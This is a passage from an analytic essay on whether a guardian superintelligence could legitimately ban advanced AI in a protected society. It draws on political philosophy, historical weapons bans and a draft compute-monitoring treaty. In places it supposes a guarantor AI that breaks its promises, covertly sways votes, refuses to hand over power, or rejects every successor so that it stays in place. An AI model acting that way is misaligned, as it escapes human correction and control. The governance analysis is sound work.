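The AI that could hold the guarantor to its promise is also the one the guarantor sees as a threat. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In such a problem, two parties would both gain from a bargain, but at least one cannot make a believable promise because it will later have the power and a reason to break it.

Suppose the guarantor would gain G by breaking its promise and seizing the zone. The zone's own AI has a probability q of retaliating successfully, which would cost the guarantor L. A guarantor that cared only about its resources would keep its promise as long as

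q × L > G.

If the zone holds a millionth of the guarantor's resources and the chance of retaliation is 10% (both figures are invented), the threatened loss has to exceed a hundred-thousandth of what the guarantor owns. The deterrent could therefore be tiny by the guarantor's standards. If 300 zones each had one and used them all at once, they would destroy only about 0.3% of its resources. Under an effective ban, the chance of retaliation, q, is zero, and the inequality fails for any positive G. The guarantee then depends entirely on the guarantor not wanting to break it.

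A small deterrent would do little against a guarantor with other motives, such as one that had decided the zone's religion was harmful and would accept any loss to end it. The guarantor could also destroy the zone's AI in a surprise attack, which lowers q. The zone has a commitment problem too, because its people can promise that their AI will only ever retaliate, but a later parliament might use it to threaten a neighbour or make it far stronger than deterrence requires. A ban removes the need to trust the zone, but it requires the zone to trust the guarantor more.

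A mistake about the guarantor would also be unusually hard to correct. Bostrom notes that when a state stagnates or ruins its economy, competitors may overtake it, foreign governments may intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology arrives from abroad, and more successful countries give reformers a model. Nothing outside a singleton could correct it in these ways, so when it goes bad "a whole civilization goes bad". He adds that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable.

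He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the hazard by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. Protected zones would provide that variety. Even under a ban, they could show one another better ways to live and take in one another's emigrants, though no zone could rescue another from the guarantor.

### Whose consent, and for how long

People might still make the ban legitimate by agreeing to it. Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without his own consent, and that people who have joined one community are bound by its majority. So if 70% of the ten million voted for protection and accepted the ban as a condition, the other 30% would have to comply. On Locke's account, a worldwide majority could bind the ten million only if they had first agreed to form a single community with everyone else. Hobbes was harsher towards dissenters. He held that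 they must either submit to the majority's decision or remain in a condition of war, in which anyone may destroy them without injustice.

A vote would also prove little if people had to choose between the guarantor's terms and life without protection among superintelligences, since they would probably accept the terms. Locke complained that many writers had mistaken the force of arms for the consent of the people. David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, granted that the earliest governments must have rested on consent, because people are so nearly equal in bodily strength, and even in mental powers, that nothing else could have brought them under authority. Nobody would be nearly equal to a guarantor, so it could rule without consent. But the people who build it may need money, chips and political support from many countries, and those countries could insist on terms while their help was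 still needed.

Founders also vote only for themselves. Locke wrote that a man must keep his own promises but cannot by any compact bind his children. In his view, a child belongs to no government until he comes of age and can choose one. A father may, however, leave his land on condition that whoever takes it joins the community, and founders could do the same by making the ban a condition of living in the zone. In Locke's scheme, a son who dislikes the condition can refuse the land and go elsewhere.

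Locke held that anyone who owns property in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws while he does so. Hume replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not accept the captain's authority by staying aboard when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. If the guarantor enforces the ban everywhere, even people with the money and languages to move abroad cannot escape it, so later generations could not have consented to it simply by staying in the zone.

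### What people would want if they knew more

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were well informed and thought clearly, whether or not they have actually agreed. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed building this test into a superintelligence. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is really in box B. Fred's volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humankind. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed and leave options open where they did not.

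Yudkowsky first thought that the AI should need less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer people into a narrow range, so that it would listen carefully for a "no". He soon decided that this rule did not belong in the initial design. Even with the rule, a permanent ban on advanced AI would need very wide agreement because it closes off a large share of possible futures, while a ban on torturing artificial minds would need much less.

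One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. He wanted the system to give people time to grow up, not to run the world forever. As people's actual decisions came to match their extrapolated volitions, power would pass to direct voting. If those volitions rejected the arrangement, the AI would replace itself with something people preferred or shut down. A guarantor built this way could enforce a ban for a time and still be committed to lifting it.

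The people under the ban could not check that commitment. Yudkowsky warned against believing a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, because humans extrapolate badly and like to meddle in other people's lives. He thought different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but this is reassuring only if the AI extrapolates well, which the ten million cannot test. He also guessed that the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning. If it withheld that reasoning, a parliament told that its citizens would favour the ban if they were wiser would have nothing to examine. Yudkowsky did not claim that the AI's conclusions would have moral authority, and felt no obligation to change his own opinions to match them.

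Small peoples have a further reason to worry, because Yudkowsky accepted that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent group and 20% another, the larger group might disenfranchise the smaller. He expected a later version of the system to contain a bill of rights but refused to write one in advance because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. His safeguard would apply only before launch. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the project off but not steer it towards a result they liked.

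### An expiry date

An expiry date mainly addresses the claims of later generations. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000. Even most of the abolitionists among them would have recoiled at interracial marriage. The founders of a zone could be as mistaken about advanced AI. If their ban lapsed after 20 years unless people renewed it, its supporters would have to make the case for it to each generation. Goertzel's proposed AI Nanny had a limit of 200 years, which is far too long to give each generation that choice.

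A short term would also limit the damage if the ban stopped benefiting the people it binds, perhaps because someone discovered a safe way to build the forbidden systems. If the chance of this were 0.1% each year, the chance of it happening before the ban ended would be about 2% for a 20-year ban and 18% for a 200-year ban.

Those figures assume that the guarantor honours the date. Nobody could make it do so, and a guarantor that had turned against the zone would ignore the date. The builders could try to write the date into its goals, but that would work only if they can give an AI the goals they intend. A guarantor that reasoned like Hobbes would think it had a duty not to give up its power.

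Even if the guarantor lifted the ban as promised, the expiry could be dangerous. If every zone's ban ended on the same day, hundreds of teams might start projects at once, each afraid that another would finish first. The guarantor would also get less warning than before the ban, because the catch-up time in Gan's model shrinks during a pause. Raising a capability ceiling in steps would avoid the rush, though the guarantor would then decide at each step whether it was safe to take the next.

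### Periodic votes

Regular votes would replace the founders' consent with that of the living. With a vote every 20 years and a voting age of 18, everyone who reached 38 would have had at least one chance to vote. The votes would also give opponents of the ban a lawful way to organise and require the guarantor to explain itself in public.

They also raise the problem of who should vote. The university's AI could endanger people outside the country, who therefore have a claim to take part. If 300 zones decided independently and all had to agree to lift the ban, a 99% chance of each voting to lift it would give only a 5% chance that they all did. If instead any zone could lift the ban for itself, a 1% chance in each would make it almost certain that at least one did, as with Yudkowsky's playing cards. A worldwide majority vote would avoid both extremes but would regularly outvote ten million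 people, who might live under a rule they had rejected at every vote.

Locke described two ways a ruler can defeat such a procedure. He can use force to stop the assembly from meeting, which puts him in a state of war with the people. Or he can use money and offices to corrupt representatives and win over the electors in advance, which Locke thought poisoned "the very Fountain of publick Security". A superintelligence would seldom need force, because it could choose which accidents to publicise before the vote and persuade each citizen separately without breaking any law. Rules could require human officials to count paper ballots and could forbid the guarantor to campaign, but a ban on campaigning might also keep voters from hearing of a real danger.

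The officials' vote count would show the public what it had decided, which would help if the guarantor wanted to keep its word but misjudged what people want. If the guarantor refused to accept the result, voters would have a stronger grievance but no more power than before. Locke's remedy of removing the offender by force assumes that the people still have some force to use.

### A jointly vetted successor

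The people and the guarantor could also agree to replace the guarantor with a new AI that both had examined. This would fix the worst feature of a permanent ban, which is that it preserves any mistakes the first builders made. The university's scientists could then build lawfully and openly, under inspection, and their system would gain power only if both sides approved it.

Locke argued that lawmakers hold a delegated power and cannot pass it to others, because the people authorised them to make laws "and not to make legislators". By that reasoning, a guarantor with a mandate from the people has no right to appoint its own successor, and the people must have a part in the choice. Yudkowsky's distinction between steering and switching off suggests a way to share it. If human judges could reject a candidate but not redesign it, a faction among them could not make the successor serve its own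 interests.

Two examinations help only if they are independent. Suppose the guarantor misses 10% of bad candidates and human judges miss half. Together they would pass 5% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if the judges relied on the guarantor's report, as they would be tempted to do if they could not understand the candidate. Both would also reject some good candidates. If each independently rejected a fifth of them, 36% would fail, and every failure would leave the old guarantor in place. A guarantor that wanted to stay could find a fault in every system the scientists proposed, or approve only a copy of itself.

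The handover would depend entirely on the guarantor's willingness to go through with it. Afterwards the successor could enforce it, but the people would have to trust the successor as they had trusted the guarantor. They would be better off only if by then they knew more about building a trustworthy AI than the original builders did. A ban on AI research, unlike a ban on finished rivals, would prevent them from learning this.

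### Freedom to leave

People who dislike the ban might be allowed to move to places where others use advanced AI. This would meet much of Hume's objection, because someone who could leave but chose to stay would have given something closer to real consent. It would also help individuals without exposing the zone to a technology that most of its citizens reject. Locke thought that a person who had consented only tacitly could leave to join another commonwealth, or found a new one in any part of the world that no one yet possessed. But he did not extend this freedom to people who had expressly consented, so a zone that followed him strictly could hold its founders to their oath and stop them from leaving, while their children remained free to go.

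The benefit of emigrating depends on who rules the destination. If the same guarantor protects the whole world, emigrants could use the medical AI that the university wanted to build but would still live under the guarantor's power. They would escape that power only if a comparable superintelligence ruled elsewhere, as in Thompson's model of competing AIs.

Nobody could force a singleton guarantor to keep the borders open. But if it closed them, people would notice quickly, because travellers would be turned back and their relatives abroad would stop hearing from them. By contrast, it could distort a vote for years without being noticed. Earlier notice helps only if people can still respond, as they might during the guarantor's first years if its builders kept a way to switch it off.

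Open borders can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Many people could not afford to go, or would not leave their parents. Those who left would probably include a large share of the doctors, engineers and scientists. If a net 2% of the population left each year, and births and deaths balanced, the ten million would fall to just under five million in 35 years. Those who stayed might then need more help from the guarantor to run their hospitals.

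Returning could be harder than leaving. An emigrant might come home with forbidden software, or with a mind so enhanced that the guarantor classed her as a rival AI. The guarantor would have to search returning travellers and might refuse to admit some. A young scientist deciding whether to leave would then have to accept that she might never be allowed to return.

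## Historical cases of outside powers barring a people from a technology

Since 1945, governments have several times barred other peoples from a technology, either by treaty or after defeating them in war. Some of these bans had an expiry date, a vote or a way to withdraw, and others had none. They are the closest thing to a test of the safeguards that a people under a guarantor might ask for.

### The Baruch Plan

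On 14 June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Nations could keep research reactors, radioactive tracers and some power production under licence.

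Baruch wanted the Authority to be the world's leader in atomic knowledge, because only the best-informed agency could tell dangerous work from harmless work. A guarantor would claim the right to judge on the same ground. Baruch also argued that a complete ban makes inspection easier. If only the Authority may lawfully run a dangerous plant, an inspector who finds one in other hands needs no further evidence of a violation. Likewise, a guarantor that banned large training runs in the country of ten million would not need to work out what the university's run was for. He conceded that the line between dangerous and harmless work was not hard and fast, and wanted it reviewed regularly.

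He also made an early estimate of breakout time. Another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but one that seized an Authority plant could do it in 12 months, or faster if it had prepared in secret. The Authority's peaceful plants would therefore shorten the warning. Baruch concluded that punishment had to be swift and that no great power should be able to block it, although the UN Charter gave five powers a veto over penalties.

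The two sides disagreed most sharply about the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how only once the system of control was working. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, cabled Washington that the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko had responded five days later by proposing a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. Control would come afterwards, according to the US Energy Department history on OSTI, and Gromyko later rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". Each side asked the other to give up its protection first. A guarantor and a people that wants its own deterrent face the same commitment problem.

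Soviet leaders publicly objected that the plan preserved an American monopoly. They also defended the veto, and when the commission voted on 30 December, Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that Gromyko thought the plan violated the Charter. But Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, makes it doubtful that better terms would have won Stalin over. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The files also cast doubt on the idea that Moscow rejected all inspection. A Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that this impression was weakening the Soviet position, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, though within the Security Council system.

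Ten members of the commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then blocked it with its veto in the Security Council and tested its first bomb in August 1949. The plan failed because it needed the agreement of a state strong enough to refuse. A guarantor with a decisive lead would not need anyone's agreement, so the failure is little evidence about whether it could impose a ban. It does suggest that builders who want others to accept a ban freely would have to limit themselves early, while those others can still refuse.

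### Research under licence in occupied Germany

On 29 April 1946, the American, British, French and Soviet commanders occupying Germany enacted the Control Council's Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research* (1946). It banned applied research on nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets, jet engines and shipbuilding, and required written permission from the commander of the occupation zone for applied research on a second list of subjects. Basic research remained legal unless it was mainly military or needed installations that would be valuable for military work because of their size or special construction. The rule on installations resembles a compute limit because it restricts equipment regardless of the research's purpose.

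Institutes needed authorisation to do any research, and the zone commander could inspect them. Every four months, institutes had to report the problems they were studying, the possible uses, their sources of money and enough data for an expert to verify the results. The Control Council also required a yearly report in plain language and the registration of all research staff. Senior scientists who had been active Nazis lost their posts, but past weapons work was not by itself grounds for dismissal. Courts could sentence offenders to prison or hard labour and, in serious cases, to death.

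According to CIA's *Research Establishments*, the agency's library held a complete set of the institutes' reports from the American zone for 1946 to 1948, including applications for authorisation. These files show that the system operated, but not whether anyone hid a project, because a scientist would have left a secret project out of his reports.

West Germany elected its own parliament in 1949, but the Occupation Statute, as printed in the Federal Register (1949), reserved to the Allies control over disarmament and "related fields of scientific research", along with the right to demand and verify information. For the next six years West Germany was the closest historical counterpart to the country of ten million, because it had its own elections, courts and schools while outside powers could veto work in some of its laboratories. The match is loose, since the Allies also kept control of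 foreign affairs and much of heavy industry.

The Allies gave up these powers in stages. Under a 1951 agreement in the UK Treaty Series (1951), some industrial limits would expire by 1 January 1953, while the outright prohibitions would last until a peace settlement unless the parties agreed otherwise. In May 1952 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised to pass German laws against developing or possessing atomic weapons, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1954). The occupation ended on 5 May 1955. Until West Germany joined the Western defence system that same month, the *Protocol on the Termination of the Occupation Regime* (UK Treaty Series, 1959) put disarmament controls under a four-member commission that included one German. Decisions required a majority, so the three Allies could outvote Germany, but Germany and any one Ally could together block a decision. No scenario for a guardian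 AI gives the protected people even that much say over inspections.

The ban on building reactors and producing uranium metal formally remained in force until 1 January 1960, according to *Fifty years of German nuclear legislation*. It lasted that long partly because the Germans failed to pass a nuclear law in 1957 that would have replaced it. The bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. By then the ban no longer had any practical effect, and a research reactor near Munich started up in October 1957.

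The ban on German atomic weapons outlasted the other Allied controls. Roos, in an account of the end of the occupation, notes that West Germany could raise an army of up to half a million men but could not make atomic or chemical weapons. By then the limit rested on a promise by Adenauer rather than on occupation law, and Germany renewed it in the 1990 treaty on reunification. Some Germans wanted more restraint than their government did. In April 1957 eighteen leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, declared that they would take no part in making, testing or using atomic weapons, while calling for peaceful atomic research. They were protesting Adenauer's plans for the army rather than judging the Allied controls, but their declaration shows that a rule imposed by conquerors can become one that many people would choose.

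### Japan's cyclotrons

Japan's physicists worked under a vaguer rule. American policy after the surrender prohibited any research that might help Japan make war again, including all research on atomic energy. In October 1945 the physicist Yoshio Nishina asked to run a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, for research in biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. The occupation authorities agreed, but withdrew permission after referring the matter to Washington. According to Low's *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan* (2006), his request prompted what happened next.

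On 20 November 1945 a US Navy officer told Bunsaku Arakatsu, who was in charge of the cyclotron at Kyoto University, that he had orders to destroy it. Arakatsu protested that it had no military use. Four days later army engineers began dismantling the four cyclotrons in Kyoto, Osaka and Tokyo, and the two from Tokyo were dumped in Tokyo Bay. The suspicion of military use had some basis, since Kyoto physicists had designed a centrifuge for separating uranium a few months before the war ended. But the centrifuge had never been built, and the engineers destroyed the wrong equipment, including a Kyoto cyclotron that was still unfinished.

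General MacArthur's headquarters said a higher authority had ordered the destruction of the cyclotrons, and the Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945) carried a correspondent's remark that MacArthur took orders only from Washington. Low traces the order to the office of General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project. Groves asked his staff to "secure" the cyclotrons, and somebody apparently took this to mean destroying them. After American scientists protested, the Secretary of War admitted that the destruction was a mistake. RIKEN, the institute where Nishina worked, still calls it a mistake in its history.

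The occupiers then sent for two American physicists who understood the equipment. They chose men who had worked on radar and knew no bomb secrets to leak to the Japanese. Any inspector of advanced research poses this risk, because the better he understands the work, the more he can teach the people he inspects. A guarantor would face the same problem when explaining to the university exactly which method it had forbidden and why.

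Investigators soon established that Japan had not made a bomb, and the army relaxed some restrictions. Research on atomic energy remained forbidden, and the authorities registered and watched everyone who knew the subject. Low found that Nishina's was the only programme they stopped, but other scientists avoided any work that might look like a violation. So the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much a ban holds back research. The Japanese also could not send letters abroad until May 1948 or import Western scientific books until 1949.

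In 1951 Ernest Lawrence, the American who had invented the cyclotron, visited Japan and persuaded reluctant officials to allow a new one. Japanese physicists finished a small machine in 1952, the year the occupation ended. The ban had lasted about six and a half years and had held. Arakatsu seemed to have forgiven the Americans by 1949. Many Japanese, however, distrusted their own government. When physicists planned a national nuclear institute in the Tokyo suburb of Tanashi in 1954, the town council opposed it by 11 votes to 10, partly because it feared military use. The institute opened anyway the next year.

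### Iraq after 1991

Of these countries, Iraq faced the most intrusive inspections. After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 required it to give up all chemical and biological weapons, every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres, and any work towards nuclear weapons. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would carry out inspections and supervise the destruction of the weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would handle the nuclear part. Iraq accepted within days but protested that the terms were unjust. An embargo on its oil exports would last until it complied.

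Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq, and they needed that access because the IAEA's routine visits to declared sites had missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium, even though Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for two decades. In September 1991 Iraqi soldiers kept a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not hand back documents about the programme. Until 1995 Iraq also denied having made biological weapons. UNSCOM made this denial untenable with purchase records showing that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. By UNSCOM's count, the weapons destroyed under its supervision included 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

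Yet the inspectors could not confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons left, because it had secretly destroyed many in the summer of 1991 and kept poor records. UNSCOM left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and inspectors did not return until November 2002. They then carried out more than 700 inspections and found some empty chemical warheads and a missile that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpile. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. Saddam Hussein had hoped to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and he had let doubts about them linger partly to deter Iran.

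The ban on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction had worked, but the countries enforcing it went to war in 2003 because they could not confirm that it had. A people under a guarantor might face the same danger if they deleted a forbidden model without witnesses, because a deleted model is hard to distinguish from a hidden one. Iraq's government also accused UNSCOM of spying, and in 1999 American officials acknowledged that their intelligence services had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Ordinary Iraqis lived under sanctions for years because of a policy they had not voted on. After 2003 their elected governments chose to stay disarmed and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009, and the Security Council lifted the remaining weapons restrictions in December 2010.

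### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons without first losing a war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and now has about 190 members. Under Article II, members without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them, and IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. A member may leave under Article X on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty was originally due to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

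The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats its members unequally. It counts only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers, and each still has its weapons. India never signed, and after its tests in May 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, published *Against Nuclear Apartheid* in the journal Foreign Affairs. He argued that if deterrence keeps the West safe, there is no good reason it should not do the same for India, and that the treaty's 1995 extension had permanently legitimized the five states' weapons. The ten million's scientists could make much the same argument against a superintelligence that forbids others. The usual reply is that every new nuclear state adds to the risk of war by accident or theft, so one more deterrent may harm the world more than it protects its owner. That is a reason to keep the number small, but it does not explain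 why these five should be the exceptions.

India gained from its defiance. The United States imposed sanctions after India's 1998 nuclear tests but had lifted most of them by the end of 2001, and in 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports let India buy civilian technology without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A guarantor that later pardoned the first zone to build a rival superintelligence would likewise teach the other zones that they could gain by defying the ban.

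North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the decision one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, claiming that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. While still a member, it had received the benefits of membership and built up the skills it later needed, so a right to leave can let members prepare to build the weapon before they withdraw. But no other member has announced its withdrawal, and more than 180 members without nuclear weapons have stayed.

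### Iran and the arithmetic of breakout

Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but disputed its meaning. Article IV recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% in natural uranium to a few per cent for power stations or about 90% for a bomb. Iran argues that the right includes enrichment, and points out that other members without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Germany, enrich uranium. Its critics reply that Iran forfeited other countries' trust by hiding its enrichment plant at Natanz until an exile group exposed it in 2002. The Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006, and Iran refused.

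Governments that wanted to stop an Iranian bomb disagreed about whether to ban enrichment or to cap and inspect it. The 2015 agreement chose the cap, letting Iran enrich to 3.67% and keep 300 kilograms of the product. Opponents thought any enrichment too dangerous because of how the work adds up. Engineers measure it by the formula

SW = P·V(x_p) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

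F, P and W are the weights of the natural uranium, the product and the waste, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in them. If the waste still contains 0.3%, the formula gives these results for the same final quantity of uranium-235:

| Enrichment level | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| 3.67% (the 2015 limit) | 59% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 60% | 97% |

A country that enriches uranium only to power-station grade has already done more than half of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. This is why the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement could not rely on its 3.67% enrichment cap alone. A ceiling on AI capability could have the same weakness if a permitted medical system contained most of what was needed to build a rival superintelligence, but nobody has a formula for calculating that share.

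The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025. About 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so by that estimate Iran had enough for ten. Israel attacked Iran that day, citing the nuclear danger, and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites on 22 June. Critics pointed out that being able to produce weapons-grade uranium quickly does not show that a country has decided to build a bomb, and American intelligence agencies had judged that spring that Iran was not building one. Supporters answered that with only days to act, waiting for proof of a decision would mean acting too late. The guarantor would face the same argument over a rival that could become dangerous between inspections.

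The bombing damaged the plants, but it also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Some Iranian legislators proposed leaving the treaty, and the foreign minister called enrichment a matter of national pride. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September. At the end of 2025 the IAEA still could not verify where the highly enriched uranium was. The bombing had probably lengthened the breakout time while making it much harder to estimate.

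### The Compacts of Free Association

Three small Pacific states live under a milder restriction. The Marshall Islands (1986), the Federated States of Micronesia (1986) and Palau (1994) left American administration and became self-governing under Compacts of Free Association. All three have seats in the United Nations. The United States defends them and may deny other countries' armed forces access to their territory. The compacts bar no technology, so this restriction most resembles a guarantor's control over what crosses a zone's border. Enforcing it takes little inspection, since a foreign naval base is hard to hide.

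Voters approved the terms in 1983, with about 79% in favor in Micronesia and 58% in the Marshall Islands. Palau took a decade longer because its constitution barred nuclear weapons from its territory unless three-quarters of voters agreed, which conflicted with American plans for ships that might carry them. After repeated votes fell short, Palauans lowered the threshold to a simple majority in 1992 and approved the compact the next year with 68%. Repeating a vote until it passes weakens the consent, though the Palauans could have kept refusing.

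In return, the islanders, who number fewer than 200,000, receive about $7.1 billion over 20 years under the compacts Congress renewed in 2024, and they may live and work in the United States without a visa. Any of the three countries can end its compact after a popular vote. But in Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, separate security agreements let the United States keep excluding other militaries even after a compact ends, until both sides agree to drop the restriction.

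The Marshallese have more reason than most peoples to distrust a protector, because the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in their islands between 1946 and 1958. In 2014 their government sued the nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament as Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. In 2016 the court declined to hear the three cases that reached it, deciding the one against Britain by its president's casting vote.

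### How the terms compare

| Case | Consent | Limits on the enforcer | What the barred people got | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Sought and refused | Disarmament as the last step | Licensed peaceful uses | Never began |
| Germany | None at first, later German pledges | None | Sovereignty and an alliance | Research controls to 1955–60, weapons pledge still in force |
| Japan | None | None | Help with rebuilding science | 1945–52 |
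| Iraq | Given after defeat | None | A promised end to sanctions | 1991–2010 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Given by ratification | A duty to negotiate disarmament | Peaceful nuclear technology | Indefinite, with three months' notice to leave |
| Compacts | Given by popular vote | None | Defence, money and the right to migrate | Until ended, with denial rights that can last longer |

Consent does not reliably predict whether a ban will hold. The bans on Germany and Japan held without it, and North Korea broke a promise it had freely made. Unequal limits have caused lasting resentment, but most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept to it for more than half a century, even though the nuclear powers still have their weapons. Protection seems to matter more. West Germany, Japan and the Pacific states could all rely on American defence, while Iraq, North Korea and Iran each feared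 a stronger enemy and had no protector they trusted. This is encouraging for a guarantor, because protection is what it offers. But eight countries are a small sample, and the United States had its own reasons for choosing whom to protect.

Compensation also works best when it is hard to withdraw. A Marshallese family already settled in Arkansas has received a more secure benefit than Iraq ever did, because the lifting of Iraq's sanctions depended on inspectors who could always request more documents.

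These cases differ from that of a guarantor superintelligence first in who enforces the ban. An officer misread an instruction and four Japanese cyclotrons were destroyed, and governments misread gaps in Iraq's weapons records and went to war in 2003. A superintelligence might well make neither mistake, and one that could see into every warehouse would have known that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. But people outside the chain of command got some of the human errors corrected. American scientists pressed the Secretary of War into admitting that destroying the cyclotrons was a mistake, and Ernest Lawrence persuaded the occupation authorities to allow a new one. Nobody would have that kind of influence over a guarantor with no equal.

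A record of success in controlling uranium also makes a ban on AI look easier to enforce than it would be. Enriched uranium stays where people put it, and making more requires ore and large, unusual equipment. A rival AI might copy itself to another country, persuade an inspector to leave or improve its own design.

Most of these bans also ended, often because the enforcers wanted something from the people they had barred. The Western allies restored West Germany's sovereignty in 1955 largely because they wanted half a million German soldiers against the Soviet Union. To end a ban this way, a protected society of ten million people would have to find something that a superintelligence wanted as much.

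## What enforcing a ban would involve: studies of monitoring

Software has no physical bulk to track, as uranium does, so plans to enforce a limit on AI usually start with the chips, which draw a lot of power and come from a handful of factories. The most detailed plan is MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Human governments led by the United States and China would enforce it, without a guarantor. But unlike the scenarios for a guardian AI, it gives specific numbers, including the size of a permitted computer and the hours of notice before a search.

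### The terms of MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft limits training runs, the computations that set an AI's internal parameters. It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

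Hardware is measured in H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter, and governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above that size. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half capacity, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Nobody could destroy AI chips without oversight, which would avoid the doubt that Iraq created by destroying weapons in secret.

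The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across many scattered sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal, and the treaty's technical body could approve a medical training run even above 10^24 FLOP, so the university in the country of ten million might get its medical system. The inspectors would probably refuse a general AI that was also good at medicine, and they, not parliament, would decide which kind of system the scientists were proposing.

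To check compliance, inspectors would work inside data centres, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared computations to see whether the results match. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A government would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, up to 20 times a year. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. Officials would interview people who used to work on the prohibited subjects and keep track of their jobs.

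Article XII allows force, which it calls "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence or about to start, a member may sabotage the computers, seize the chips or destroy the facility. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures, such as sanctions. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

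A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its larger clusters as it left, and others could still attack it if it then worked towards superintelligence. The treaty would become much like a guarantor's ban for a country that had signed freely but later changed its mind.

### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three jobs: preventing prohibited use of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to be feasible, because inspectors can cut the power to a declared facility as a last resort and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Finding hidden chips is harder, because a small facility looks like any other building.

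| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering it | Visibility if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Hard to miss |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Mostly detectable |
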